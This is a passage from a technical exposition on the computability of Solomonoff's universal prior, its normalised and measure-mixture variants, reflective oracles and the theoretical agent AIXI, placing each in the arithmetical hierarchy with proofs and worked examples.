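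Legg also shows that there are individual sequences that only complex predictors can learn. For every n, there is a sequence of complexity at most n + O(log n) that only predictors of complexity at least n can learn, again up to constants. To construct one, he combines all predictors shorter than n bits into a single predictor that always follows the one with the fewest errors so far. On the adversarial sequence for this combined predictor, the predictor with the fewest errors at each step makes another, so every predictor's error count grows without limit.

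Such sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. A faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), also works.

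Legg concludes that no elegant and highly general computable theory of prediction exists. This holds for the full class of computable sequences, but a simple predictor learns every sequence that anyone could generate in practice, although it would take far too long to run. Legg considers prediction in the limit trivial when computation time is limited for the sequences but not for the predictors.

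Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity at most n". For each such system there is a number m such that, for all n above m, the system cannot prove any true statement of this form. Otherwise a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then print p. This program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log n bits to specify n, so p would have a complexity of about log n. But p must have a complexity of at least about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that m is of the order of 1,000 for reasonable formal systems. On that estimate, such a system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to 10,000, even though such programs exist.

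### The adversarial sequence of Solomonoff's prior

Carnap and Legg restricted the patterns and kept the predictor computable. Solomonoff's prior M learns all computable patterns, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter prove this directly from dominance. Suppose M were computable. Conditional M, a quotient of two values of M, would then be computable too. Define a sequence z by

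z_t = 0 if M(1 | z₁…z_{t−1}) > 1/2, and z_t = 1 otherwise.

If the conditional probability of a 1 is above 1/2, that of a 0 is below 1/2, since the two add up to at most 1. Each symbol of z therefore has a conditional probability of at most 1/2, and multiplying these probabilities gives M(z₁…z_t) ≤ 2^(−t). But if M is computable, so is z, and the source that prints z with certainty is a computable measure. M dominates it with some constant w > 0, which gives

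2^(−t) ≥ M(z₁…z_t) ≥ w > 0

for every t. This is impossible, because 2^(−t) falls below any positive number. If w were 2^(−300), for example, the contradiction would appear at step 301.

An algorithm may be unable to detect when a probability is exactly 1/2, but this does not affect the result. The program can calculate the conditional probability of a 1 to within 0.05, then print 0 if the calculated value is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The true conditional probability of each printed symbol is then at most 0.55, so the probability of the first t symbols is at most 0.55^t, which also tends to zero.

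There is no contradiction, because M is not computable. But z still exists, and M(z₁…z_t) ≤ 2^(−t) follows from the definition of z alone. M never gives the correct next symbol of z a probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can print z.

### Why a mixture needs semimeasures

A mixture of only the computable measures, without the semimeasures, is not computable either. It dominates every computable measure, so it learns every computable pattern, and each of its components is computable. But to calculate the mixture, an algorithm would need a list of programs that compute all the computable measures and nothing else, and no algorithm can produce one. If one could, we could give the measure in position i the weight 2^(−i). The first 20 measures would then determine the mixture's value to within a millionth, and further ones would give any desired accuracy. The mixture would be computable, and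 so would its adversarial sequence. The source that prints that sequence would be on the list, which would lead to the same contradiction as for M.

The same problem arises for ordinary functions. Suppose an algorithm could list all the functions from numbers to numbers that some program computes on every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃, and so on. The function g(x) = f_x(x) + 1 would then also be computable on every input, so it would be on the list as f_i for some i. But then f_i(i) would equal f_i(i) + 1, which is impossible.

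All *programs* are easy to list by going through the possible program texts in order, and a universal program can run any program on the list. Some of these programs never halt on some inputs, so they compute only partial functions. Suppose program i takes a number x, runs program x on input x, and adds 1 to the result. On input i, it would have to run itself and add 1 to its own output. There is no contradiction, because program i simply never halts on input i.

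As Sterkenburg describes it, Levin's framework applies this solution to probabilities by admitting the semimeasures of all monotone machines. An algorithm can list these machines, so the mixture M of their semimeasures belongs to the class that M dominates. A monotone machine cannot use z to produce a contradiction, because it can compute only rising lower bounds on the values of M. It can guess which symbol is less probable, but later bounds may reverse the guess, and the machine cannot erase what it has printed. If it waits until it is certain, it may wait forever and print only a finite string, and M can dominate such a machine without contradiction.

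Other definitions in the field rely on the same step. Sterkenburg mentions Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of random sequences, which uses a class of semicomputable tests that contains a universal test.

### The same argument with oracles

M is not computable, but it does nearly as well as any other lower semicomputable semimeasure. Sterkenburg argues that this does not make it the best method of its own kind, because a prediction method has to produce forecasts, and forecasts are conditional probabilities. Leike and Hutter showed that conditional M is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Anyone who accepts M as a possible method should therefore accept all limit-computable predictors as its competitors, and M is not the best of these.

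An algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate the forecasts of any limit-computable predictor to any accuracy, so it can use the rule with the margin of 0.05 to print an adversarial sequence for that predictor. The sequence is itself limit computable, because an algorithm with a halting oracle produces it. The original predictor loses more than 0.8 bits at every step, while a competitor that gives every symbol of the sequence probability 1 has no loss. Since M is limit computable, there is a limit-computable sequence that M never learns, although another limit-computable predictor gets every symbol right.

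Sterkenburg concludes that the proof also works with stronger oracles, at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If a predictor is computable with some oracle, its adversarial sequence is computable with the same oracle, so no level contains a predictor that learns all the sequences of that level. Putnam's original proof also covers predictors whose forecasts can only be approximated from below, because the proof only requires confirming at some point that a probability has risen above 1/2.

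A universal predictor for a given level exists one level higher. M learns all computable sequences, and its forecasts are at level Δ⁰₂. If we give the universal machine a halting oracle and repeat the construction, we get a prior that learns all limit-computable sequences, with forecasts at level Δ⁰₃. Sterkenburg's argument therefore does not affect the guarantee that M does nearly as well as every computable predictor, but it refutes the claim that this guarantee extends to all predictors that are no harder to compute than M.

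### Reflective oracles

The argument assumes that the oracle's answers are fixed, so that the adversary can use them to print a definite sequence. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which sometimes answer at random. With such an oracle, there is a class of predictors with a universal member.

A reflective oracle, as defined in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), answers queries that each specify a program, an input, a symbol and a fraction p. The program may use random bits and may query the same oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs that symbol on that input with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For a program that sometimes fails to halt,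 the oracle distributes the missing probability over the possible symbols so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, so "yes" would be wrong. If the oracle always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so "no" would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering "yes" with probability exactly 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

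The same thing happens when a program is designed to defeat a predictor. Suppose a predictor gives half of its weight to its own adversary and half to a coin that produces a 1 with probability 0.6. The adversary queries the oracle about whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is above 1/2 and outputs the opposite symbol. If the adversary outputs a 1 with probability r, the predictor's probability for a 1 is r/2 + 0.3. Setting r = 1 gives 0.8, which would make the adversary output a 0, and setting r = 0 gives 0.3, which would make it output a 1, so neither value is consistent. At r = 0.4, the predictor's probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle can answer "yes" with probability 0.6, which makes the adversary output a 1 with probability 0.4. The adversary is therefore a random source that the predictor already includes among its hypotheses.

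With a reflective oracle, an algorithm can find the probability of any output by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty queries determine the probability to within a millionth. An algorithm can also list all programs that use the oracle, and each yields a full measure because the oracle fills in any missing probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the resulting class contains every computable measure. It also contains a mixture that dominates all its members, so it has a universal element without using semimeasures. The mixture's forecasts are computable with the same oracle.

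Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that there is a limit computable reflective oracle. The first proof that reflective oracles exist was not constructive, and it had seemed possible that they all lay outside the arithmetical hierarchy. With the limit computable oracle, the universal predictor is also limit computable.

This is compatible with the result about levels, because predictors that use a reflective oracle are only some of the limit-computable predictors. An algorithm with a halting oracle can still print an adversarial sequence for the universal member of this smaller class. That sequence is limit computable, but no program with the reflective oracle prints it. Putnam's two conditions also remain incompatible, since the universal member learns every computable sequence and therefore is not computable.

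Researchers developed reflective oracles mainly to solve a problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition called a *grain of truth*. A large class of strategies with this property is hard to find, because the class must also contain the best responses of players who have such priors. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The second player's best response is to choose the opposite of what the first is likely to choose, just as an adversarial sequence does the opposite of what a predictor expects. Several researchers proved that the problem has no solution under various conditions.

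The class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle solves the problem. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike shows that for every lower semicomputable prior over environments computable with such an oracle, the Bayes-optimal policy is also computable with the oracle. An agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

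Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they provide a solution. In a known, infinitely repeated game, their Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In unknown games, the players use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Their main theorem is that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game with several players, meaning that for every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1 over time.

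These theorems require all players to use the same oracle, and they do not cover opponents whose strategies lie outside the class, such as some that need a halting oracle. They also give no computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their solution can be approximated as closely as one likes, but only by a limit computation.

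## Four versions of Solomonoff's prior and how computable each is

Because M is a semimeasure, it leaves some probability after every string for the case that nothing follows. A forecaster who knows that the sequence will continue can either divide this probability among the possible next symbols or leave out the programs that cause it. Both methods give a prior that learns every computable pattern, but the second is harder to compute.

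### The four definitions

Solomonoff's own remedy was normalisation. The normalised prior M_norm gives the empty string probability 1, and for every string x and next symbol a it sets

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Its forecast for a 1 after x is therefore M(x1) divided by the sum of M(x0) and M(x1). The forecasts for 0 and 1 now add up to 1, and their ratio is the same as under M.

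The measure mixture M̄ removes the programs that print only finitely many symbols. Its definition is

M̄(x) = lim M(xy), summed over all strings y of length n, as n → ∞.

For a given n, the sum is the probability that the output begins with x and has at least n more symbols. A program that stops printing after 50 symbols contributes nothing once xy is longer than 50 symbols, so only programs with infinite output contribute in the limit.

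*Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) compares a semimeasure to a flow through a branching network. One unit enters at the root. Each node passes some of its flow to the branch for 0 and some to the branch for 1, and the rest leaks away. M(x) is the flow that reaches node x, and M̄(x) is the part of that flow that never leaks. The paper proves that M̄ is the largest measure that nowhere exceeds M, if measures may have a total below 1.

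The total of M̄ is M̄(ε), where ε is the empty string. It equals the probability that the universal machine prints forever, which is below 1. Dividing M̄ by this constant gives the fourth version, M̄_norm.

The small machine from the first section shows how the versions differ. The program 00 prints ones forever, 01 prints 11 and then nothing more, 10 prints the alternating sequence, and 11 copies coin flips. M̄ drops the program 01, which has weight 1/4, so M̄(ε) is 3/4.

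| | M | M_norm | M̄ | M̄_norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the empty string | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Probability of 11 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 5/16 | 5/12 |
| Probability of 111 | 9/32 | 81/160 | 9/32 | 3/8 |
| Forecast for a 1 after 1 | 9/14 | 9/14 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Forecast for a 1 after 11 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |

After the first 1, the program 01 still raises the probability of another 1 under M and M_norm, but M̄ already excludes that program because it will later stop printing. The program prints nothing after 11, and at that point the three versions other than M give the same prediction.

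All four versions keep the guarantees for computable sources. M_norm is at least as large as M on every string, so its logarithmic loss is never greater. For M̄, suppose M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x, where μ is a computable measure. Summing this inequality over all continuations of x of length n gives w · μ(x) on the right, because μ loses no probability, while the left side tends to M̄(x) as n grows. M̄ therefore dominates μ with the same constant w, and so does M̄_norm, which is larger than M̄.

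### The table of levels

Leike and Hutter determine the level of each version both as a function that assigns a probability to a string and as a conditional probability. In their notation, a backslash means "but not", so Σ⁰₁ \ Δ⁰₁ means lower semicomputable but not computable.

| Version | Probability of a string | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁ \ Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ \ (Σ⁰₁ ∪ Π⁰₁) |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂ \ (Σ⁰₁ ∪ Π⁰₁) | Δ⁰₂ \ (Σ⁰₁ ∪ Π⁰₁) |
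| M̄ | Π⁰₂ \ Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ \ (Σ⁰₂ ∪ Π⁰₂) |
| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃ \ (Σ⁰₂ ∪ Π⁰₂) | Δ⁰₃ \ (Σ⁰₂ ∪ Π⁰₂) |

M is lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach M(x) from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to its total whenever another minimal program p has finished printing x. The adversarial sequence against M shows that M is not computable. The conditional M is a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions, and M(x) is never zero, so the conditional is limit computable by the arithmetic lemma. It is not upper semicomputable. M(x) is itself a conditional probability given the empty string, so an algorithm that approached the conditional from above would also give falling upper bounds on M(x), and these, together with the rising lower bounds, would make M computable. The conditional is not lower semicomputable either, but this needs a separate proof.

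M_norm(x) is a product of finitely many quotients of this kind, so it is limit computable. It is neither lower nor upper semicomputable, because its values for all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1. An algorithm with rising lower bounds for all these values could subtract the bounds for the other strings from 1 to get a falling upper bound for x. M_norm would then be computable, which the adversarial argument rules out because M_norm dominates every computable measure.

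An ordinary algorithm cannot compute M̄(x), even in the limit. With a halting oracle, an algorithm can produce upper bounds that fall to M̄(x), but it cannot determine how close they are. The conditional M̄ is a quotient of two such values. Even with the oracle, an algorithm can only produce guesses that converge to it and may rise and fall on the way. An ordinary algorithm can do the same for the conditional M. M̄_norm has a total of exactly 1, so by the same subtraction, one-sided bounds computed with a halting oracle would give its values to any accuracy. That is impossible, so no such bounds exist, and an algorithm with the oracle can only produce guesses that converge to the values of M̄_norm.

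The upper limits in the table hold for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove the lower limits (the parts after the backslash) for M̄ and M̄_norm only for machines they construct for the proofs.

### Why a forecast has no rising lower bound

Suppose an algorithm has the following lower bounds on M(x) and M(x1) after three stages of its search:

| Stage | Bound on M(x) | Bound on M(x1) | Ratio |
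|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

Both bounds only rise, but the ratio falls at stage 2 because the algorithm finds more programs that print x, none of which has yet printed a 1 after it. The ratio rises at stage 3, when programs with a total weight of 0.25 have printed that 1. The next stage may raise or lower it.

The algorithm can still prove a lower bound on the forecast. M(x) is at most 1, so at stage 3 the forecast for a 1 is at least 0.45. If the search has also found programs of total weight 0.15 that print other strings of the same length, M(x) is at most 0.85 and the forecast is at least 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. This bound never falls, but it does not reach the true forecast. Some programs print fewer symbols than x contains and then compute forever. The algorithm can never rule out that they will print x, so its upper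 bound for M(x) must include their weight. The proven bound tends to M(x1)/(M(x) + s), where s is the total weight of those programs. For long strings it is almost useless. If s is 0.1 and M(x) is 2^(−20), the bound tends to about a hundred-thousandth of the true forecast.

Some other algorithm might find better lower bounds without going through the quotient. Sterkenburg has a short proof that none can, which uses Putnam's original construction. Suppose an algorithm produces lower bounds that rise to the conditional M. Then the following program prints an infinite sequence:

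1. Examine the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until the lower bounds confirm, for one of them, that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2.
2. Print that string and then a 0.
3. Do the same with the strings that extend the printed output by a block of ones, and repeat forever.

The search in the first step always ends. The sequence of ones is computable, so M learns it, and the probability of another 1 must eventually rise above 1/2. The lower bounds converge to the true value, so the program eventually confirms this. Every later search also ends, because the output so far followed by ones forever is again a computable sequence. The program has to examine the strings in parallel because, if it checked them one at a time, it could wait forever at one where the probability is 1/2 or less.

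The whole printed sequence is therefore computable, so M's probability for the correct next symbol must tend to 1 on this sequence too. But the program infinitely often prints a 0 after a confirmed string, and each time M's probability for a 1 was above 1/2, so its probability for the 0 was below 1/2. This contradicts the convergence to 1.

With limit computation, the proof fails at the confirmation step, because a guess that is above 1/2 may fall below it after the program has printed the 0.

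Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof was longer, and they replaced it with Sterkenburg's in the journal version. Their proof starts from an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, while the other symbols need not follow any computable rule. For some such sequence z, M does not learn the repetition, because it infinitely often gives the repeated symbol a probability below some fixed number less than 1.

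The proof compares M with a semimeasure that uses M's forecasts at the odd positions and predicts the repetition with certainty at the even ones. If the conditional M were lower semicomputable, this semimeasure would be too, and M would dominate it with some constant c > 0. On z, the forecasts at the odd positions cancel in the ratio of the two, so the product of M's forecasts at the even positions could never fall below c. But infinitely many of these factors are below a fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to zero, and the conditional M cannot be lower semicomputable. This longer proof starts from the fact that M may miss a simple regularity when the symbols around it are not computable, a limitation the shorter proof does not mention.

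### Approaching the measure mixture from above

Let Sₙ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x and then has at least n more symbols. Sₙ(x) is a finite sum of values of M, so an algorithm can approach it from below. Sₙ(x) never increases as n grows, because any output with at least n + 1 symbols after x also has at least n. Its limit as n → ∞ is M̄(x).

It follows that M̄(x) ≥ q if and only if

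for every n and every fraction r < q, there exists a stage k at which the lower bound on Sₙ(x) is above r.

An algorithm can check the last condition by running its search for k steps, and the statement has the form ∀∃, so it is Π⁰₂. A halting oracle makes it possible to calculate the falling upper bounds S₁(x), S₂(x) and so on to any accuracy.

Leike and Hutter state the equivalence with M̄(x) > q on the left, but their right-hand side can also hold when M̄(x) = q, if every Sₙ(x) is slightly larger than q. Stating the result with M̄(x) ≥ q avoids this problem with ties, which also affects the literal definition of a computable function.

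### A machine on which the measure mixture is not limit computable

Leike and Hutter show that M̄ can fail to be limit computable by building a universal machine U′ for which the values of M̄ encode the answers to a problem that is too hard for limit computation. The problem can be deciding membership in any set A that is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂, such as the set of programs that halt on every input.

For each number n, let pₙ be a program that first prints 1ⁿ⁺¹0, which is n + 1 ones followed by a zero. It then runs program n on inputs 0, 1, 2, … in turn, printing a 0 each time a run halts. If program n halts on every input, pₙ prints zeros forever; otherwise, it prints nothing more once it reaches the first input on which program n doesn't halt.

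U′ uses the first symbols of its input to choose among three routines. The machine U in the table is any ordinary universal machine.

| Input begins with | What U′ does | Probability of this beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 1ⁿ⁺¹0 | Runs pₙ | 2^(−n−2) |
| 00 | Runs U on the rest of the input | 1/4 |
| 01 | Runs U on the rest and swaps 0 and 1 in the output | 1/4 |

U′ is universal because it can run every program of U. The third routine makes the contributions of U cancel. Those contributions are unknown, but through the second and third routines together, U contributes exactly as much to the string 1ⁿ⁺¹0 as to its mirror image 0ⁿ⁺¹1. The only other contribution to either string comes from pₙ, since every program in the first routine begins its output with a 1, and only pₙ begins with exactly n + 1 ones followed by a zero. M̄ counts pₙ only if it prints forever. Therefore

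M̄(1ⁿ⁺¹0) − M̄(0ⁿ⁺¹1) = 2^(−n−2) if n is in A, and 0 if it is not.

For n = 3, the difference is either 1/32 or 0. If M̄ were limit computable, an algorithm could subtract its current guesses for the two values and answer "yes" whenever the result was above 1/64. Because the guesses converge, the answer would eventually become correct and stay correct. The same method with the threshold 2^(−n−3) would work for every n, so A would be limit computable, but A was chosen not to be.

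Both published versions reverse the two terms of the last inequality, which makes the difference negative. The journal version also compares the difference with the full gap, 2^(−n−2), but the guesses would never reach that threshold if they approached the gap from below. The threshold should be half the gap, as in the 2015 version.

For M̄_norm, we divide both values by M̄(ε). This number is less than 1, so the gap grows and the same threshold still works.

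M has no such gap on U′. Every pₙ prints 1ⁿ⁺¹0 whether or not it gets stuck afterwards, so the difference M(1ⁿ⁺¹0) − M(0ⁿ⁺¹1) is 2^(−n−2) for every n and contains no information about A. A program counts towards M(x) once it prints x, which takes a finite time if it happens at all. To count towards M̄(x), it must also print another symbol after every symbol it prints. This is a ∀∃ condition, and it puts M̄ one level higher in the hierarchy than M. An older definition of value for the agent AIXI, which considers only futures that never end, is harder to compute for the same reason.

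The extra level does not add any learning ability. M̄(x) is never larger than M(x), so M dominates every source that M̄ dominates. M̄_norm is a constant multiple of M̄, so it dominates the same sources as M̄.

### Whether the result holds on every machine

Leike and Hutter proved their lower limits for M̄ and M̄_norm on one specially built machine, so the limits may depend on how that machine was built. In the journal version, they leave open whether the limits hold on every universal machine.

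M̄ is not limit computable on any universal machine, which follows from a theorem that had appeared a year earlier. In *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016) studied the probability that a universal monotone machine prints forever when its input is random, which is exactly M̄(ε). They proved that on every universal monotone machine this number is *2-random*, which means that its binary digits pass every statistical test that an algorithm with a halting oracle can carry out. Such an algorithm cannot calculate a 2-random number to any desired accuracy. If it could, it could produce ever smaller intervals containing the number, and the number would fail a test by lying in all of them. M̄(ε) is therefore not limit computable, and neither is M̄.

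Their proof first constructs a single monotone machine whose probability of infinite output is 2-random. Every universal machine runs this machine after some codeword, so its probability of infinite output is the sum of a fixed fraction of that number and the contribution of all other inputs. An algorithm with a halting oracle can approximate both parts from above. By a known theorem, the sum of two such numbers is 2-random if one of them is.

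A shorter argument, which does not need randomness, shows that M̄ is not limit computable. Suppose an algorithm with a halting oracle could compute M̄(ε) for some universal machine. The machine has a codeword cₙ that makes it run pₙ and ignore all further input. Split M̄(ε) into the contribution from inputs beginning with cₙ and the contribution from all other inputs. The oracle gives upper bounds that fall toward each contribution. Once the sum of these bounds is close enough to the known total, each bound must also be close to its own contribution. The first contribution is 2^(−|cₙ|) if pₙ prints forever and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm could tell whether pₙ prints forever. Since pₙ prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input, the algorithm could decide this for every n, which is impossible even with a halting oracle.

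The theorem does not settle the other three entries in the lower half of the table, M̄_norm and the two conditional probabilities, because M̄(ε) cancels out in all three. Bienvenu and colleagues show how much this can matter by constructing a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose leak-free part is α times the fair-coin measure, where α is a number from which one can compute the answer to every Π⁰₂ question. This leak-free part is as hard to compute as such a function can be, but dividing it by its total gives the fair-coin measure, which is computable. Their semimeasure is not universal, so the example does not show that M̄_norm is ever limit computable. But any proof that it never is would have to rely on more than how complex the total is.

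Some quantities of this type do change with the machine. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that every individual infinite sequence to which a measure like M̄ gives positive probability is computable. Suppose M̄ gives a sequence probability p, and let q be a fraction between p/2 and p. From some position onwards, M gives each initial segment of the sequence less than 2q. To find the next symbol, an algorithm waits until the lower bound on M for one of the two continuations reaches q. This will happen for the correct continuation, since M gives it at least p. The wrong continuation must then have less than q, because the two together have less than 2q.

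Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), in *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle*, found that the total probability of all computable infinite outputs is exactly 1/2 on some universal machines. The probability of printing forever, whether or not the output is computable, can never be such a simple number. Its level is the same on every universal machine, but the information it contains can differ. Barmpalias and colleagues show that there are two universal machines for which neither probability of infinite output helps to compute the other. By contrast, the ordinary halting probability of any universal machine is enough to compute those of all the others.

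### The mixture over all computable measures

Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor should choose M. A weighted sum of all computable measures also learns every computable source, and it is a proper measure, not a semimeasure. He also finds its assumption that the data come from a computable measure more natural than M's assumption that they come from a lower semicomputable semimeasure. He thinks the best interpretation of M's assumption is that a monotone machine with random input produces the data. The data could then end, which changes the original problem of predicting a sequence that continues.

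M could still be preferable if the other mixture were much harder to compute. Sterkenburg gives no level for that mixture, and his definition does not determine one, because it allows any list of the computable measures and any positive weights. The weights could even encode the answers to arbitrarily hard problems. The relevant level is therefore the lowest one that a suitable choice of list and weights can reach.

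The most obvious mixture uses the standard list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, gives number i the weight 2^(−i), and leaves out those that are not measures. It is not the best choice, because it is Π⁰₂ and not limit computable, just like M̄. With a halting oracle, an algorithm can discover that an entry loses probability and remove it, so it can approach the mixture from above. But the total of the remaining weights would be enough to determine which entries are measures. Determining this is as hard as determining which programs halt on every input, since a machine that prints one more symbol for each successive input on which program n halts yields a measure only if program n always halts.

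A better way to build the list is to repair faulty entries and keep them. Each program on the list is supposed to produce, for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, a table of the probabilities of all strings up to length k, with an error of at most 2^(−k). Every computable measure has a program that does this. Other programs fail at some k, either because they never produce the table or because its entries do not add up or contradict the earlier tables. A halting oracle can determine for each k in turn whether the next table will appear, and an algorithm can check any table that does. At the first failure, the algorithm keeps the last good table and treats all further symbols as fair coin flips.

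The repaired list includes every computable measure. It includes nothing else, because each entry comes from either a correct program or a finite table followed by coin flips. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, finitely many entries determine the mixture to any given accuracy, and an algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate each entry. The mixture and its forecasts are therefore limit computable. The mixture is neither lower nor upper semicomputable, for the same reasons as M_norm, so its exact level is Δ⁰₂ \ (Σ⁰₁ ∪ Π⁰₁).

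The mixture is still limit computable if its weights are based on Kolmogorov complexity K and rescaled to add up to 1, since a halting oracle can also compute K. With these weights, its error bounds for computable sources are as good as M's, up to a constant. M's only computability advantage over the mixture is that M's unconditional values are lower semicomputable. Prediction uses conditional probabilities, which are limit computable for both.

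M̄ has an extra level because it must remove the weight of any program that gets stuck, and whether a program gets stuck depends on everything it will ever do. The repaired list also shows that requiring every hypothesis to produce infinite sequences does not add this level, since the repaired mixture meets the same requirement without it. When a program gets stuck, its entry in the repaired list continues with coin flips and keeps its weight, so there is no need to know in advance whether it will get stuck.

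Sterkenburg similarly asks why, if a limit-computable measure such as M_norm is acceptable as a predictor, we shouldn't use a mixture over all limit-computable measures. That mixture would learn more than M_norm, but it can't be limit computable, because no predictor that learns all limit-computable sequences is. An ordinary computer can approach M_norm's forecasts in the limit, but not the mixture's.

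## How computable the reward-seeking agent AIXI is

Solomonoff's prior predicts a sequence that it cannot influence. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a version of the same prior to choose actions, which affect what it observes next. It aims to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it does not know in advance. To place AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, Leike and Hutter first ask how hard it is to calculate the value of an action, and then how hard it is to pick the action with the highest value.

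### Actions, percepts and value

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts so far form the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action after every possible history. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

An *environment* ν gives the probability of every sequence of percepts for every sequence of actions, and the probability of a percept cannot depend on later actions. Like the sources in M, the environments are lower semicomputable semimeasures, so the probabilities of the next percept after a history may sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter informally describe the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends. The *universal mixture* ξ is a weighted sum of all these environments, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).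 It is the counterpart of M for an agent and is also lower semicomputable.

Whether the mixture is lower semicomputable depends on how one specifies an environment. Leike and Hutter use the probability of the whole percept sequence. If each environment instead had to supply a lower semicomputable probability for the next percept alone, the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable. As *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, one can always write an environment as a product of next-percept probabilities, but this equivalence seems to fail when those probabilities have to be lower semicomputable. The obstacle, as for conditional M, is that a next-step probability is a quotient.

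A *discount function* γ gives each step a weight, and the weights of all steps have a finite total. Let Γ_t be the total weight from step t onwards. The value of a policy after a history h of t − 1 steps is

V(h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ γ(k) · r_k · ν(e_t … e_k | h),

where the sum runs over all steps k from t onwards and all percept sequences e_t … e_k, r_k is the reward in the percept e_k, and the policy supplies the actions. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. If the environment ends, no more rewards follow, but those already received still count. The optimal value V\*(h) is the highest value that any policy attains, and V\*(ha) is the highest value after taking action a next.

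Three agents maximise this value under different assumptions:

- AIMU knows the true environment, which is a computable measure and therefore never ends.
- AINU knows the true environment, which may be any lower semicomputable semimeasure.
- AIXI does not know the true environment and maximises value under the mixture ξ.

Since ξ is a lower semicomputable environment, AIXI is a special case of AINU, so every upper bound on the difficulty of AINU also applies to AIXI.

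To see how such an agent plans, suppose its mixture contains two environments. In one, with weight 3/4, lever α always gives a reward of 1 and lever β gives 0. In the other, with weight 1/4, the rewards are reversed. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pulling α first has the value 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 7/8, because a reward of 0 would reveal the second environment and the agent would then switch to β. Pulling β first has the value 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 1/2 = 5/8. The agent therefore pulls α, and both values already account for what it would learn from the first pull.

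### Calculating values and breaking ties

The optimal value V\*(ha) is a quotient whose denominator is Γ_t times the probability of the history. To approximate the numerator, one chooses a planning horizon m and works backwards through the tree of possible futures, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and summing over the possible percepts at each of the environment's turns. Because rewards are never negative, better lower bounds on the probabilities can only raise the result, and so can a longer horizon. The numerator is therefore lower semicomputable. The denominator is too, so by the arithmetic lemma the quotient is limit computable, or Δ⁰₂.

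Picking the best action is harder because two actions, α and β, may have exactly the same value. The policy therefore needs a rule for ties, such as preferring α. Under this rule the agent takes β if V\*(hβ) > V\*(hα), which is a Σ⁰₂ condition, and α if V\*(hα) ≥ V\*(hβ), which is a Π⁰₂ condition. An algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate both values to ever greater accuracy, answering "α" at first and switching to "β" if β turns out to be better. The optimal policy is therefore limit computable with a halting oracle, which makes it Δ⁰₃.

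An agent that accepts slightly worse actions does not need to detect ties. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value after every history is less than ε below the optimal value. To find such a policy in the limit, an algorithm can keep its current choice of action until another action's approximate value is higher by more than a fixed margin. The approximations converge, so the algorithm switches only finitely often, and its final choice is worse than the best action by at most the margin. A limit-computable ε-optimal policy therefore exists for every ε > 0.

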